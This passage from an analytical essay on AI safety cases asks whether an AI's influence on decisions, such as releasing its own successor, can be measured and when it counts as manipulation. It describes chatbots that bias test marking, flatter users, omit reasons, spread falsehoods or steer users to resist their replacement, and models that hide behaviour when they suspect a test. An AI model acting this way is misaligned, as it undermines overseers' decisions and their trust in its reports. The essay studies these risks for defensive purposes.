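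Farquhar and colleagues go further and remove the incentive. They combine the diagrams with Pearl's path-specific effects and calculate the reward as if the agent's action had no effect on a "delicate" part of the world, such as users' preferences. In one simulation, a person blocks the short route to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river, because the short route is worth 10 points and the long one only 1. An agent with the modified reward gains nothing from the push and takes the long route.

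In principle, a developer could treat its release decision as delicate in this sense, which would support a trustworthiness argument. But it would need a good enough model of the committee, the staff and perhaps millions of users to calculate what would have happened without the AI's influence. Removing the AI's incentive to influence the decision might also not remove its influence. When Farquhar and colleagues simulated a system that recommends articles, their method slowed drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. They conclude that the method makes an agent safe only if unintended side effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be harmful.

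They suggest that political beliefs may meet this condition, because most people can think critically and independently and are influenced in many different directions. Those influences may be less varied when many people consult copies of the same model.

### An example: releasing a successor

A hypothetical company wants to replace its chatbot with a stronger successor. Its staff use the current chatbot throughout their work, including when they evaluate the successor's safety. The protected decision is whether to release the successor, and the safety case covers the current chatbot's influence on that decision. The successor could also affect the decision, for example by behaving well only during the tests, but that would need a separate claim.

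Five executives decide by majority vote. Their rules allow release only if the successor fails no more than 20 of 2,000 test conversations and the head of safety recommends it in writing. The company could withdraw the successor within a day, although by then some customers might have built their work around it. The executives rely on five inputs, and the current chatbot has a path to each:

| Input | Path from the current chatbot |
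|---|---|
| The number of failed tests | The chatbot marks the successor's answers, and an engineer reports the total |
| The choice of tests | The chatbot has written many of the company's tests, which engineers reuse |
| The head of safety's recommendation | The chatbot drafts a summary of the results, which the head of safety edits |
| Customer feedback | The chatbot talks to customers, who write to the company, and the product team passes on their views |
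| The executives' own understanding | Executives ask the chatbot to explain the results |

The claim tree has a branch for each path, followed by the two side-claims:

- Top claim: the current chatbot will not manipulate the release decision, and reversing its lean would change the probability of release by at most 5 percentage points.
  - Marking: the chatbot does not overlook enough failures to change the result. Evidence: engineers mix 100 known failures into the answers and count how many it catches.
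  - Tests: the tests would expose dangerous behaviour even if the chatbot had slanted the ones it wrote. Evidence: the successor's results on a second set of tests, which people wrote without AI.
  - Recommendation: the summary does not steer the head of safety. Evidence: a provisional verdict that the head of safety wrote from the raw results before reading the summary.
  - Customers: public demand cannot loosen the safety limit. Evidence: the release rules and the minutes of earlier meetings.
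  - Executives: they do not discuss the successor with the chatbot before the vote. Evidence: access logs and signed statements.
  - Combination: the total effect stays within 5 points when the chatbot leans the same way on every path. Evidence: trials with practice committees.
  - Completeness: no other important input carries the chatbot's influence. Evidence: an outside auditor's reconstruction of the last release decision.

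A small bias in the marking could decide the outcome. Suppose the successor really fails 24 tests, which is four too many. If the chatbot catches all 24, the company doesn't release the successor. If the chatbot is biased towards release and misses each failure with a probability of one in four, it will miss at least four about 88 per cent of the time, which is enough for the successor to pass. The bias therefore raises the probability of release by about 88 percentage points, provided that the chatbot's mistakes are independent and the executives follow the count.

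On average, the chatbot would overlook only six failures, so it would mark 99.7 per cent of the answers correctly. Human experts who checked 200 answers at random would have a better than even chance of finding none of its mistakes. The 100 planted failures are a much stronger test because, if they resemble the real ones, the chatbot would overlook about 25 of them.

The same lean would make no difference to a successor that fails 5 tests, and almost none to one that fails 60. If one candidate in ten resembled the one with 24 failures and the lean never affected the other nine, the average effect would be about 9 points. The company should therefore test its claim on close cases, where the chatbot has the most influence.

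The recommendation path resembles a problem that Carlucci and colleagues describe in code review. An AI agent submits its code with an explanation, which shapes what even a careful, unhurried reviewer expects to find. They inferred this from how the tasks fit together and did not observe it in a company. As a precaution, the head of safety can record a provisional verdict before reading the summary. This takes little effort and shows whether the verdict changes afterward.

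The company limits the effect of customer feedback by letting complaints delay a release but not letting enthusiasm excuse a failed test. This rule protects the safety limit without anyone having to find out which customers the chatbot influenced. It protects less well against a chatbot whose users resist its replacement, since their protests could still delay the successor. The executives might accept that risk if the current chatbot is safe. If they are replacing it because it is dangerous, they most need to prevent delay, so they would need a different rule.

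The weakest part of the case is the choice of tests. Carlucci and colleagues describe a cycle in which an AI agent writes code, the company adds it to its codebase, and the agent reads the codebase before writing more. Over months, the company's tests and its idea of normal behaviour come to reflect the agent's judgement. Reviewers can approve every change correctly and still miss the drift, because they look at one change at a time. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that this happens in practice, but it could happen without bad intent from the AI or carelessness from the staff.

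A gap in the tests would also undermine other branches of the tree. The planted failures show whether the chatbot recognises a bad answer, but they can't reveal a question that nobody asked the successor. The head of safety's provisional verdict depends on the same results. Only the second set of tests could expose the gap, and its writers may have learned what to look for from the first set. The company could have the second set written by outsiders who have never seen its tests. If it can't, it should narrow the top claim to say that the chatbot will not distort how people mark, summarise or discuss the test results. It should also state that the claim does not cover the choice of tests.

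## Can an AI system's influence on a decision be measured?

The hypothetical company in the release example has to show that reversing its chatbot's lean would change the probability of release by at most 5 percentage points. The direct test is to set the lean by a coin toss, let people work with the AI, and compare their decisions. Researchers have done this for one step of a path, from an AI to an expert who advises a decision-maker, and found a very large effect. Testing a whole path that ends in a real release decision would require far more of those decisions than any company makes.

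### A trial with leans set by coin toss

*Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 analysts advised the board of a fictional farming cooperative. The board wanted to know whether to extend the cooperative's subsidised advisory service to every farm or discontinue it. The analysts all had experience of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on data the researchers had made up.

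Before making a recommendation, each analyst had to make four analytical choices, each between two defensible options. A coin toss for each choice decided which option the agent would favour, and a fifth toss decided which way it would lean on the recommendation. The agent was instructed to make the best honest case for its side, without inventing data, and to give way if the data clearly contradicted that side. The analysts did not know about the coin tosses or the instructions.

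If the agent had no influence, the analysts' choices would have matched its lean about half the time. They matched 86 per cent of the time. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a sensational account in a Chinese technology outlet, gives the figure for each choice:

| Choice | The two options | Agreement with the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
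| How to weight farms | Every farm equally, or larger producers more heavily | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or their levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

Analysts who follow the agent's lean 86 per cent of the time, whichever way it points, choose the first option 86 per cent of the time when the agent favours it and 14 per cent when the agent opposes it. The trial's estimate of the agent's effect on these choices is the difference, 72 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 83).

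According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI site, in 77 per cent of decisions the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. In 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Having a view beforehand gave analysts limited protection against the agent's influence. In the 38 cases where the analyst had stated a preference before the agent spoke, analysts changed their minds 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed and 6 per cent of the time when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan, then gave way on two of the choices when the agent proposed something different.

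Expertise did not clearly help either. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, self-rated skill, education and trust in AI did not reliably predict who would follow the lean, but a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Iqbal's *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud as they worked with an agent on a data-science task. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and they finished less of the task as a result.

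### Early choices and the final recommendation

The agent's direct advocacy for or against the rollout had a smaller effect. When it favoured rolling out the service, 54 per cent of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured discontinuing. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 percentage points. If the advocacy had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time (p = 0.069), which is above the conventional 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

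The four earlier leans were much more informative. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers used those leans alone to predict whether each analyst would recommend rolling out or discontinuing, and were right 82 per cent of the time. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

The board's instructions help to explain this. It wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent but did not define productivity, and each analytical choice could move the estimate by several points. Suppose the service raised yield per hectare by 5 per cent but also made farming more expensive, so that yield per unit of cost rose by only 2 per cent. The service would meet the board's threshold on the first measure and miss it on the second, so choosing the measure nearly determined the recommendation. By the time the agent argued for or against a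 rollout, the analyst already had an estimate above or below the threshold and had little left to decide.

A developer that watches for an AI arguing in favour of release could therefore miss its influence at an earlier stage. In the release example, the head of safety's provisional verdict would reveal a bias in the AI's summary, but it would come too late if an engineer had already taken the chatbot's advice on which answers count as failures.

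Researchers need to confirm the 82 per cent figure with new analysts. Four coin tosses have 16 possible combinations, so the trial had only about three analysts for each. A model that learns a separate answer for every combination would seem to predict about 75 per cent of recommendations even if every analyst had decided by tossing a coin, because in a group of three such analysts, 75 per cent on average share the majority answer. A simpler model is less prone to this error, especially if the researchers test it on analysts whose answers they did not use to build it.

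A consistent lean could also have an effect larger than 17 points. The researchers randomised the direction of the agent's lean separately for each decision, so an agent might argue for a rollout after steering the analyst towards a method that made the service look useless. A model that really favoured a rollout might lean towards it at every stage. Only about three analysts would have had an agent whose four analytical leans all raised the estimate, and about three would have had one whose leans all lowered it. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the difference between those two situations, which matters most for a safety case.

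### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the researchers asked the analysts why they had chosen each option over the alternative. The analysts could not look back at their conversations with the agent. In their answers, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed every analytical lean were about as confident as the rest, averaging 71 out of 100 against 73.

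The analysts may still have remembered where the arguments came from. They were asked for their reasons, and a person convinced by a colleague usually gives the colleague's reason without naming the colleague. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that six of them guessed the study was about AI's influence on people, though none guessed that the agent's views came from a coin toss.

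It hardly matters to a board whether a report's author was persuaded by an AI agent, went along with it to save time or would have reached the same view alone, because a report with sound reasons and no mention of the agent looks the same in each case. In the blog post *AI advice and expert judgment*, the statistician Turner (2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. People also overlook influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which manipulated asking prices swayed estate agents as much as students. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on professional judgement.

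A developer can't trace an AI's influence through its staff by interviewing them, because they may pass that influence on without realizing it and so leave it out of an honest account.

### How far the trial's results extend

Chance is unlikely to explain such a large effect on the analytical choices, but the trial has other limits. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, which matters less for the 72-point effect on those choices than for the borderline effect on the recommendation. The analysts were new to agriculture, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The cooperative was fictional, so they also had no stake in it. An engineer who has spent a year on a model may be harder to influence.

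The agent's behaviour was also unusual, because the researchers had told it to take sides. An ordinary agent can still have a lean. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without a set lean, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. But an agent can have a default choice without arguing hard for it, so an ordinary lean could have less influence than the leans in the trial.

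For a safety case built on decisions, the largest gap is the lack of a board. The analysts were potential intermediaries, but their advice reached no decision-maker. A real board might have questioned the measure of productivity or asked for a second opinion, or it might have accepted the report without reading it in full.

Another 11 analysts in the trial chose to work without the agent. Six of them made errors serious enough to invalidate their results, compared with three of the 50 who used it. This is not a fair test of the agent's benefits, because people who avoid AI may differ in other ways, but it suggests that removing the AI from a path could make the decision worse.

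### Experiments that end with the partner

Most experiments on AI influence also measure only the effect on the person in the conversation. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three poor ones. Participants rated the options before and after discussing them with an AI assistant, which was either neutral or had a hidden aim of promoting a poor option. For emotional problems, participants switched to a poor option in 42.3 per cent of cases with the assistant that had the hidden aim and 12.8 per cent with the neutral one.

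A third assistant had the hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics, but the tactics did not reliably make it more effective. Most participants found even the misleading assistants helpful. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a commentary on the journal version published in September 2026, questions what a hospital can learn from a survey in which doctors say they are satisfied with an AI. The same doubt applies to user ratings used as evidence for launching an AI system.

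Physicians did worse in a more demanding test. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested 225 physicians on anonymised cases from their own field. Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. The rate of harmful decisions was 2 per cent under the first set and 49 per cent under the second, and clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision under the second set, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model.

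These results differ sharply from those of an early test of the same ability. In Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), participants made fictional business decisions based on more material than they could absorb without help, while a model tried to lead them to the wrong answer without arousing suspicion. The most aggressive version of the model reduced the number of correct decisions but made people suspicious. The subtler versions had no statistically significant effect. The studies used different people and tasks, so they do not measure how much models have improved.

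In all three experiments, there is a better and a worse answer, which makes harm easy to score. Herdağdelen and colleagues chose questions without a single right answer, which are closer to the judgements in a release decision. An accuracy test would miss the agent's influence on such questions, because either option would pass.

Some recent experiments found little or no influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for ordinary use. One version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung,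 2026) found that participants considered an AI adviser more convincing than a human one, but that neither adviser changed what they decided to donate.

A plausible explanation for the contrast is that the analysts needed an answer more than Kalla's participants did. Kalla's participants already had a view on the policy and could use a chatbot for weeks without discussing it. The analysts could not finish without choosing a measure, and most had no settled view on which to use when the agent suggested one. If that explanation is right, a developer should look for strong influence where staff bring the AI questions they have to answer, and should not assume that a reassuring result from casual conversation applies there.

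### How many decisions would a measurement need?

Suppose a developer compares two groups of n decisions, made with opposite leans, and that a release is about as likely as not, so p = 0.5. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2p(1−p)/n). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect δ at the conventional 5 per cent level, the developer needs δ to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

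n ≈ 16p(1−p)/δ²

A developer typically makes a few major release decisions a year. At four a year, the wait would be:

| True effect | Decisions needed in each group | Time to collect both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 72 points | about 8 | 4 years |
| 17 points | about 140 | 70 years |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 800 years |
| 1 point | 40,000 | 20,000 years |

The formula is only rough for very large effects, but it shows why 50 analysts were enough to detect the effect on the analytical choices and too few to test the recommendation. With 25 in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only an effect of about 40 points or more. If the true effect on the recommendation was 17 points, it would have been significant only about 22 per cent of the time. The non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that the agent's direct advocacy was harmless.

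A safety case has to show that an effect is small, which is harder still. If the true effect is zero, a developer needs about 1,700 decisions in each group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out an effect of 5 points or more in either direction. If the true effect is 3 points, which would satisfy the company's claim, the developer needs about 7,700 in each group, because it has to distinguish 3 points from 5.

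A study using five-person practice committees would still need 16,000 people to get 1,600 decisions in each of two groups, because the five members of a committee produce one decision together.

The developer can reduce the number of decisions needed by testing where the effect is concentrated. In the release example, biased marking had an average effect of about 9 points, which would take about 500 decisions per group to detect. With only the close candidate, the effect was about 88 points, and ten decisions per group would be plenty. The developer would then have to estimate how often real candidates come that close to the limit, and would still need many trials to show that the effect on close cases is small.

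### Simulated decisions and routine work

Researchers can study large numbers of decisions in experiments. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made choices in 30 settings. The AI disproportionately offered considerations that supported their initial leanings, yet on average its advice moved them away from those leanings. A developer who had examined only the AI's answers might have predicted the opposite, as most of the experts Schwardmann surveyed did. That is a good reason to measure people's decisions as well as the AI's answers.

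A developer could extend the farming trial by giving the analysts' reports to practice boards. If the boards' decisions varied with the original coin tosses, the experiment would show that the lean had influenced those decisions through the reports. Adding more boards would not make up for having too few analysts. A thousand boards reading the same 50 reports would measure the effect of those reports precisely, but there would still be only 50 independent cases of an agent influencing an analyst. Practice boards also do not face a competitor's launch date or answer for the consequences of their decisions.

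Routine work offers more realistic cases. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Much of that work must involve small choices of method, and a company could randomise which option its agents favour in some of them. Kalla's experiment shows that random assignment over weeks of ordinary use is feasible.

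Giving staff deliberately one-sided advice could damage real work, and tracking the results intrudes on their privacy. A milder design would have the agent answer as usual on some randomly chosen days and, on the others, first ask for the employee's view or give the best case for each option. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest both remedies for agents in general. If employees chose differently on the two kinds of day, the company would learn how much the agent's usual lean affects their decisions, without instructing it to be biased.

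The company would still be measuring small choices and would have to work out their effect on the release. Suppose reversing a lean changes the probability of choosing a particular measure by 72 percentage points, and switching measures changes the probability of a particular recommendation by 30. If the lean affects the recommendation only through the choice of measure, and that choice has the same effect whoever prompted it, then the lean's effect on the recommendation is 0.72 × 0.30, or about 22 points. Multiplying effects this way lets a developer combine frequent observations of early steps with simulations of later ones. But the estimate can be badly wrong when paths interact, as with the committee that needed both a favourable memo and favourable feedback.

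### Records of where an argument came from

Herdağdelen and colleagues had both the conversations and the written answers, so they could see that 77 per cent of analysts had repeated the agent's points. A company that keeps its logs could make the same comparison. When the head of safety gives a reason for releasing a model, software could search the AI's earlier output for versions of that reason.

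A match would show where the reason had appeared, but not that the AI changed anyone's mind. Competent statisticians often give the same standard argument for the same method, and an agent trained on their textbooks will give it too. It would help to have a control group of analysts whose agent favoured the other option. If they used the argument just as often, the first group's agent probably was not its source. The search would also miss an idea that someone had thoroughly reworded, or a choice that nobody discussed.

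Recording the alternatives to a decision may be more useful than recording who made it. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Poldrack, 2026) presents a research tool that links analytical decisions to their evidence and origin. Studies with the tool also used multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat a calculation under many defensible combinations of choices to see whether the conclusion holds.

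For the farming cooperative, the four choices produce 16 analyses. If all 16 put the benefit above the board's threshold, the estimate would have been above it whichever way the agent leaned on those choices, and nobody would need to measure how persuasive the agent was. If nine were above and seven below, the board would know that the answer depended on judgement calls and could make them itself. The method covers only the choices that somebody has listed, so it would not reveal a better measure that neither the agent nor the analyst had considered.

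Someone also has to read the records. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If the company uses another AI to search the records, that AI can also influence the decision.

### Can a developer avoid measuring each path?

An inability argument would make this work unnecessary, since an AI that cannot sway anyone has no influence to pass on. Tests like Anthropic's human decision sabotage evaluation could support one if participants resisted a model that was trying hard to mislead them. The results from physicians and analysts suggest that this argument is unlikely to work for experts who use AI to help with their judgements. The analysts' agent told no lies, and Sabour and colleagues found that an AI with a hidden aim could sway people without special tactics. An inability argument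 might still work for a narrow claim, such as that occasional remarks in everyday chat do not change users' political views much.

A trustworthiness argument looks more practical, because a developer can test the model thousands of times without recruiting anyone. The developer could give the model the same results in every run, label them as coming from either its own successor or another company's model, and check whether it recommends a more lenient method for one of them. With 1,600 runs under each label, the developer would have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and the runs might take an afternoon.

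Passing that test would be evidence that the model does not favour its successor, but only if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. A model that recommended the lenient method under every label would also pass, and could still raise the probability of release. The agent that picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs had no stake in the cooperative. To check the 5-point limit, the company could instead repeat the safety analysis under every defensible method.

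## When does influence that passes through other people count as manipulation?

Even an exact measurement of an AI's effect on a decision would not show that the AI had manipulated anyone. An honest and useful chatbot also changes what its users want, and a sensible developer changes its plans to suit those users. If a safety case covers one conversation, a reviewer can check the transcript for lies or threats. But a reviewer examining a decision may find only an executive who listened to sincere people, and whatever the chatbot did to those people may have happened months earlier.

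Suppose a company plans to replace its chatbot with a newer model, and four people ask the executive in charge to keep the old one for longer:

- The flattered user has shown the chatbot a poem every evening for a year, and it has praised all of them, including the bad ones. The user writes that no other model understands their work.
- The misinformed user heard from the chatbot that the new model can't open old conversations, which is false. The user passes this on as a warning.
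- The analyst works for the company and asked the chatbot to help compare the two models. It gave four good reasons to keep the old one and left out equally good reasons to switch. The analyst's memo repeats the four.
- The satisfied user has tried both models and prefers the old one because its answers are shorter.

All four believe what they tell the executive. A safety case for this decision needs a test that distinguishes the satisfied user from at least some of the others. Without one, the company could keep its promise only by building a chatbot that no one would miss if it were gone.

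### Bypassing reason

Most philosophers describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). The standard example of bypassing reason is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where an unseen message makes someone buy a drink without thinking. Nothing like that happened to any of the four. A looser version counts any influence that works on feelings instead of reasons. That would include the flattery, but also a graphic poster about texting while driving or a smart suit at a job interview.

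Akbulut and colleagues take a middle position. They define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason, and treat deception as a special case. They build on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which holds that deception always circumvents rational decision-making. The misinformed user is a problem for that view, because the lie misled the user without circumventing their reasoning. Nothing was wrong with that reasoning, since a warning would have been the right response if the new model really couldn't open old conversations.

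The analyst is an even harder case because the chatbot's arguments were true. Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that people can manipulate others with good reasons and sound arguments. Manipulators choose reasons because they work, and the ones that work best are sometimes good reasons. In one example, a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming adopts whatever other policies poll well, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin thinks the candidate manipulated the voters, even if those policies are correct and the voters support them for good reasons.

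The agent in Herdağdelen and colleagues' farming trial closely fits this description. Its arguments may have been honest, but a coin toss decided which side it took.

### Trickery

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares manipulating someone to operating three levers in them, which control belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what people think they have reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from the setting the manipulator considers ideal. Leaving out relevant facts can count as manipulation, as when a charity doesn't mention how much of each donation pays for salaries.

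On this account, the chatbot manipulated the analyst if it regarded the missing reasons as relevant, and it manipulated the flattered user if it regarded the poems as bad. If it sincerely rated the poems highly, it misjudged them but did not manipulate the user. Whether chatbots have such beliefs is debatable, but a developer can test for something similar. The developer could give the chatbot the same poem, say that a stranger wrote it, and ask for a mark out of ten. If the mark is much lower than its praise to the user suggested, the praise did not reflect the chatbot's assessment.

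Other philosophers judge influence by whether the belief or emotion it produces is objectively faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of it. This test is easier to apply to a machine, but it would count the remark about old conversations as manipulation even if the chatbot had made an honest mistake. That is too broad, since an encyclopedia with a misprint does not manipulate its readers.

### Hidden influence

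Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. They call influence covert when the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it. The analyst is a good example, having seen every argument the chatbot gave but none of those it left out. The flattered user is a less clear example. Anyone can notice praise, but the user may not know that the chatbot praises everyone.

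Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is done openly. In an example Klenk borrows, a father keeps telling his daughter how frightened her parents will be if she goes to New York, and guilt makes her cancel the trip. A chatbot could do the same by telling users that the company will delete it unless they complain. They would know exactly what they were being asked to do and might still do it out of guilt.

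Klenk instead argues that manipulators are careless about whether their method shows the other person any reasons. In a later essay, *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk calls this indifference, because "careless" wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy. The account fits a chatbot that learned to flatter because flattery earned good ratings, whether or not it had any intentions. It also applies to intermediaries. Klenk observes that people often share fake news to show which group they belong to. A user who repeated the claim about old conversations only to show loyalty to a campaign might therefore be manipulating others, while the misinformed user, who wanted to warn the company, was not.

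### Incentives, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, adapt these debates to AI. They discuss four features that a definition could use:

- Incentive: influencing people in this way increases the system's reward in training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
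- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off. The difficulty is choosing what to compare it with, because people also change without any AI.

They don't settle on a definition. One they consider leaves out intent and defines manipulation as covert, harmful behaviour that the system had an incentive to perform. They find this somewhat too broad, because a system trying out random behaviour in training might behave this way once by accident.

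Applying this version means looking at both how the company trained the chatbot and what the chatbot said. If the company rewarded thumbs-up ratings, the chatbot had an incentive to flatter. It probably had no incentive to make the false remark, unless such remarks kept customers from leaving and the company rewarded that. An incentive alone is not a sign of manipulation, though. The short answers that the satisfied user likes would also have earned good ratings, and unlike the flattery, they are neither covert nor harmful.

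### Where the verdicts differ

The table shows whether the chatbot manipulated each person it talked to. It leaves the executive aside.

| Person | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Hidden influence | Incentive, covertness and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattered user | Only on a loose reading | Yes, if the chatbot rated the poems lower than it said | Doubtful, because praise is easy to notice | Yes, if ratings rewarded empty praise that the user took for honest criticism |
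| Misinformed user | No, on a strict reading | Yes for a lie, no for a mistake | Yes for a lie, no for a mistake | Only if training rewarded such falsehoods |
| Analyst | No | Yes, if the chatbot regarded the missing reasons as relevant | Yes, if the chatbot chose what to omit in order to steer the analyst | Only if training rewarded one-sided advice |
| Satisfied user | No | No | No | No |

Another of Gorin's examples raises a doubt even about the case of the satisfied user, which looks easy. Someone plans to tell you a huge lie in two months and gives you sound advice until then to win your trust. They have to leave the country before they can tell the lie. Gorin judges that they were manipulating you all along, though everything they told you was true and useful. A chatbot that gave short, clear answers in order to make itself hard to replace would be doing something similar. The satisfied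 user would write the same letter, and only the chatbot's purpose would differ.

### Can a side effect of training manipulate?

Noggle holds that an action is manipulation only if it is intended to lead someone astray. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that this emphasis on intention fits badly when the AI itself manipulates, rather than a person using it. Most people think AI systems lack intentions, yet manipulation that emerges without intention may be a greater threat than people who use AI to manipulate.

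The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps the ones that hold people's attention. It could end up with tricks that people would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen them. One response is that manipulation never requires intent. Another is that the algorithm does something similar to manipulation but not the same, and a third is that the manipulation comes from designers who took too little care. The philosopher Marcia Baron suggests a standard between intent and accident, under which people manipulate if they aim to get their way and are reckless about how, even if they don't realise it.

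Legal systems also differ on this. Carroll and colleagues note that US law requires intent for market manipulation and UK law does not.

They also report a definition of intent designed for algorithms, under which a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. GPT-4o probably did not meet these conditions regarding its own retirement. It had no obvious way to observe OpenAI's decision from inside a conversation with a user, and there is no sign that it foresaw the #Keep4o protest. Whether it intended to win the user's approval is less clear, since approval often shows in the user's next message.

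*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* also argues that the influence of recommender systems and generative AI can be non-accidental without being intentional. For example, if training strengthened a habit of flattery because users rewarded it, the flattery is not random, but it need not involve a plan.

A developer could test whether a chatbot is planning to influence a decision by varying what it is told the decision depends on. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system appears to be planning if it adapts its behaviour to keep its influence over people. The developer could tell the chatbot in some test conversations that user ratings will decide whether it stays in service, and in others that the number of emails to customer support will decide. If the chatbot flattered users equally in both, the flattery would look like a habit. If it began urging users to send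 emails only when emails mattered, the developer would have much more reason to worry. A chatbot that suspected a test could hide this behaviour, so a reassuring result would be weaker evidence than an alarming one.

Intent should not matter for the claim itself. A committee that releases a dangerous model because of misleading ratings has made the same mistake whether or not the old model planned it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) includes intent partly to distinguish systematic manipulation from chance, but a developer can make that distinction by counting how often the behaviour occurs.

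Intent matters much more for the evidence. If a chatbot flatters people only out of habit, the company can keep the flattery from affecting its decision through ratings by no longer using them. A chatbot that was trying to stay in service would look for another way to influence the decision, perhaps one that nobody had tested. Tests of the known ways of influencing the decision are therefore good evidence about influence that is a side effect, but poor evidence about influence that the chatbot plans.

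### The executive to whom nobody lied

An example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow has the same structure as the executive's situation. A man who wants to get into a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer believes him and asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules require her to do as the officer asks. The officer is sincere and nobody has deceived the psychiatrist, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is correct to describe the man as manipulating her too, though in a different way. He changed her situation without changing her beliefs. Noggle would call this manoeuvring, and compares it to herding cattle and manipulation to riding a horse.

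The executive is in the psychiatrist's position if the company can't afford to lose the customers who are threatening to cancel. The executive may know that the chatbot flattered these customers and give in to them anyway.

More often, the executive will rely on what people tell them. The misinformed user would then give the executive a false belief about the new model. The user's honesty doesn't prevent this, and may even make the claim more convincing. In *Othello*, Iago uses a misplaced handkerchief to make Othello suspect his wife, and a manipulator can use a sincere person the same way. This is also the easiest distortion to correct, because the company built the new model and can check whether it opens old conversations.

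The flattered user's letter may contain nothing false, because the user really does feel understood. The executive's only mistake is to infer that the chatbot is a good judge of poetry, or that the user is better off with the chatbot. The analyst's four reasons are also true, and the mistake there is to assume that the analyst had seen the case for switching. If a thousand flattered users write in, the executive may also count their letters as a thousand independent judgements, when they all result from one habit of one model. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues explain that financial regulators generally describe market manipulation as giving a false sense of real supply and demand, which can mislead traders who never deal with the manipulator.

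A sceptic could reply that by this standard somebody is always manipulating every decision-maker. Politicians, for example, get letters from voters who have read misleading newspapers. The executive heard mostly true statements, drew their own conclusions and could have asked where the views came from. If they didn't ask, they might have been careless rather than manipulated.

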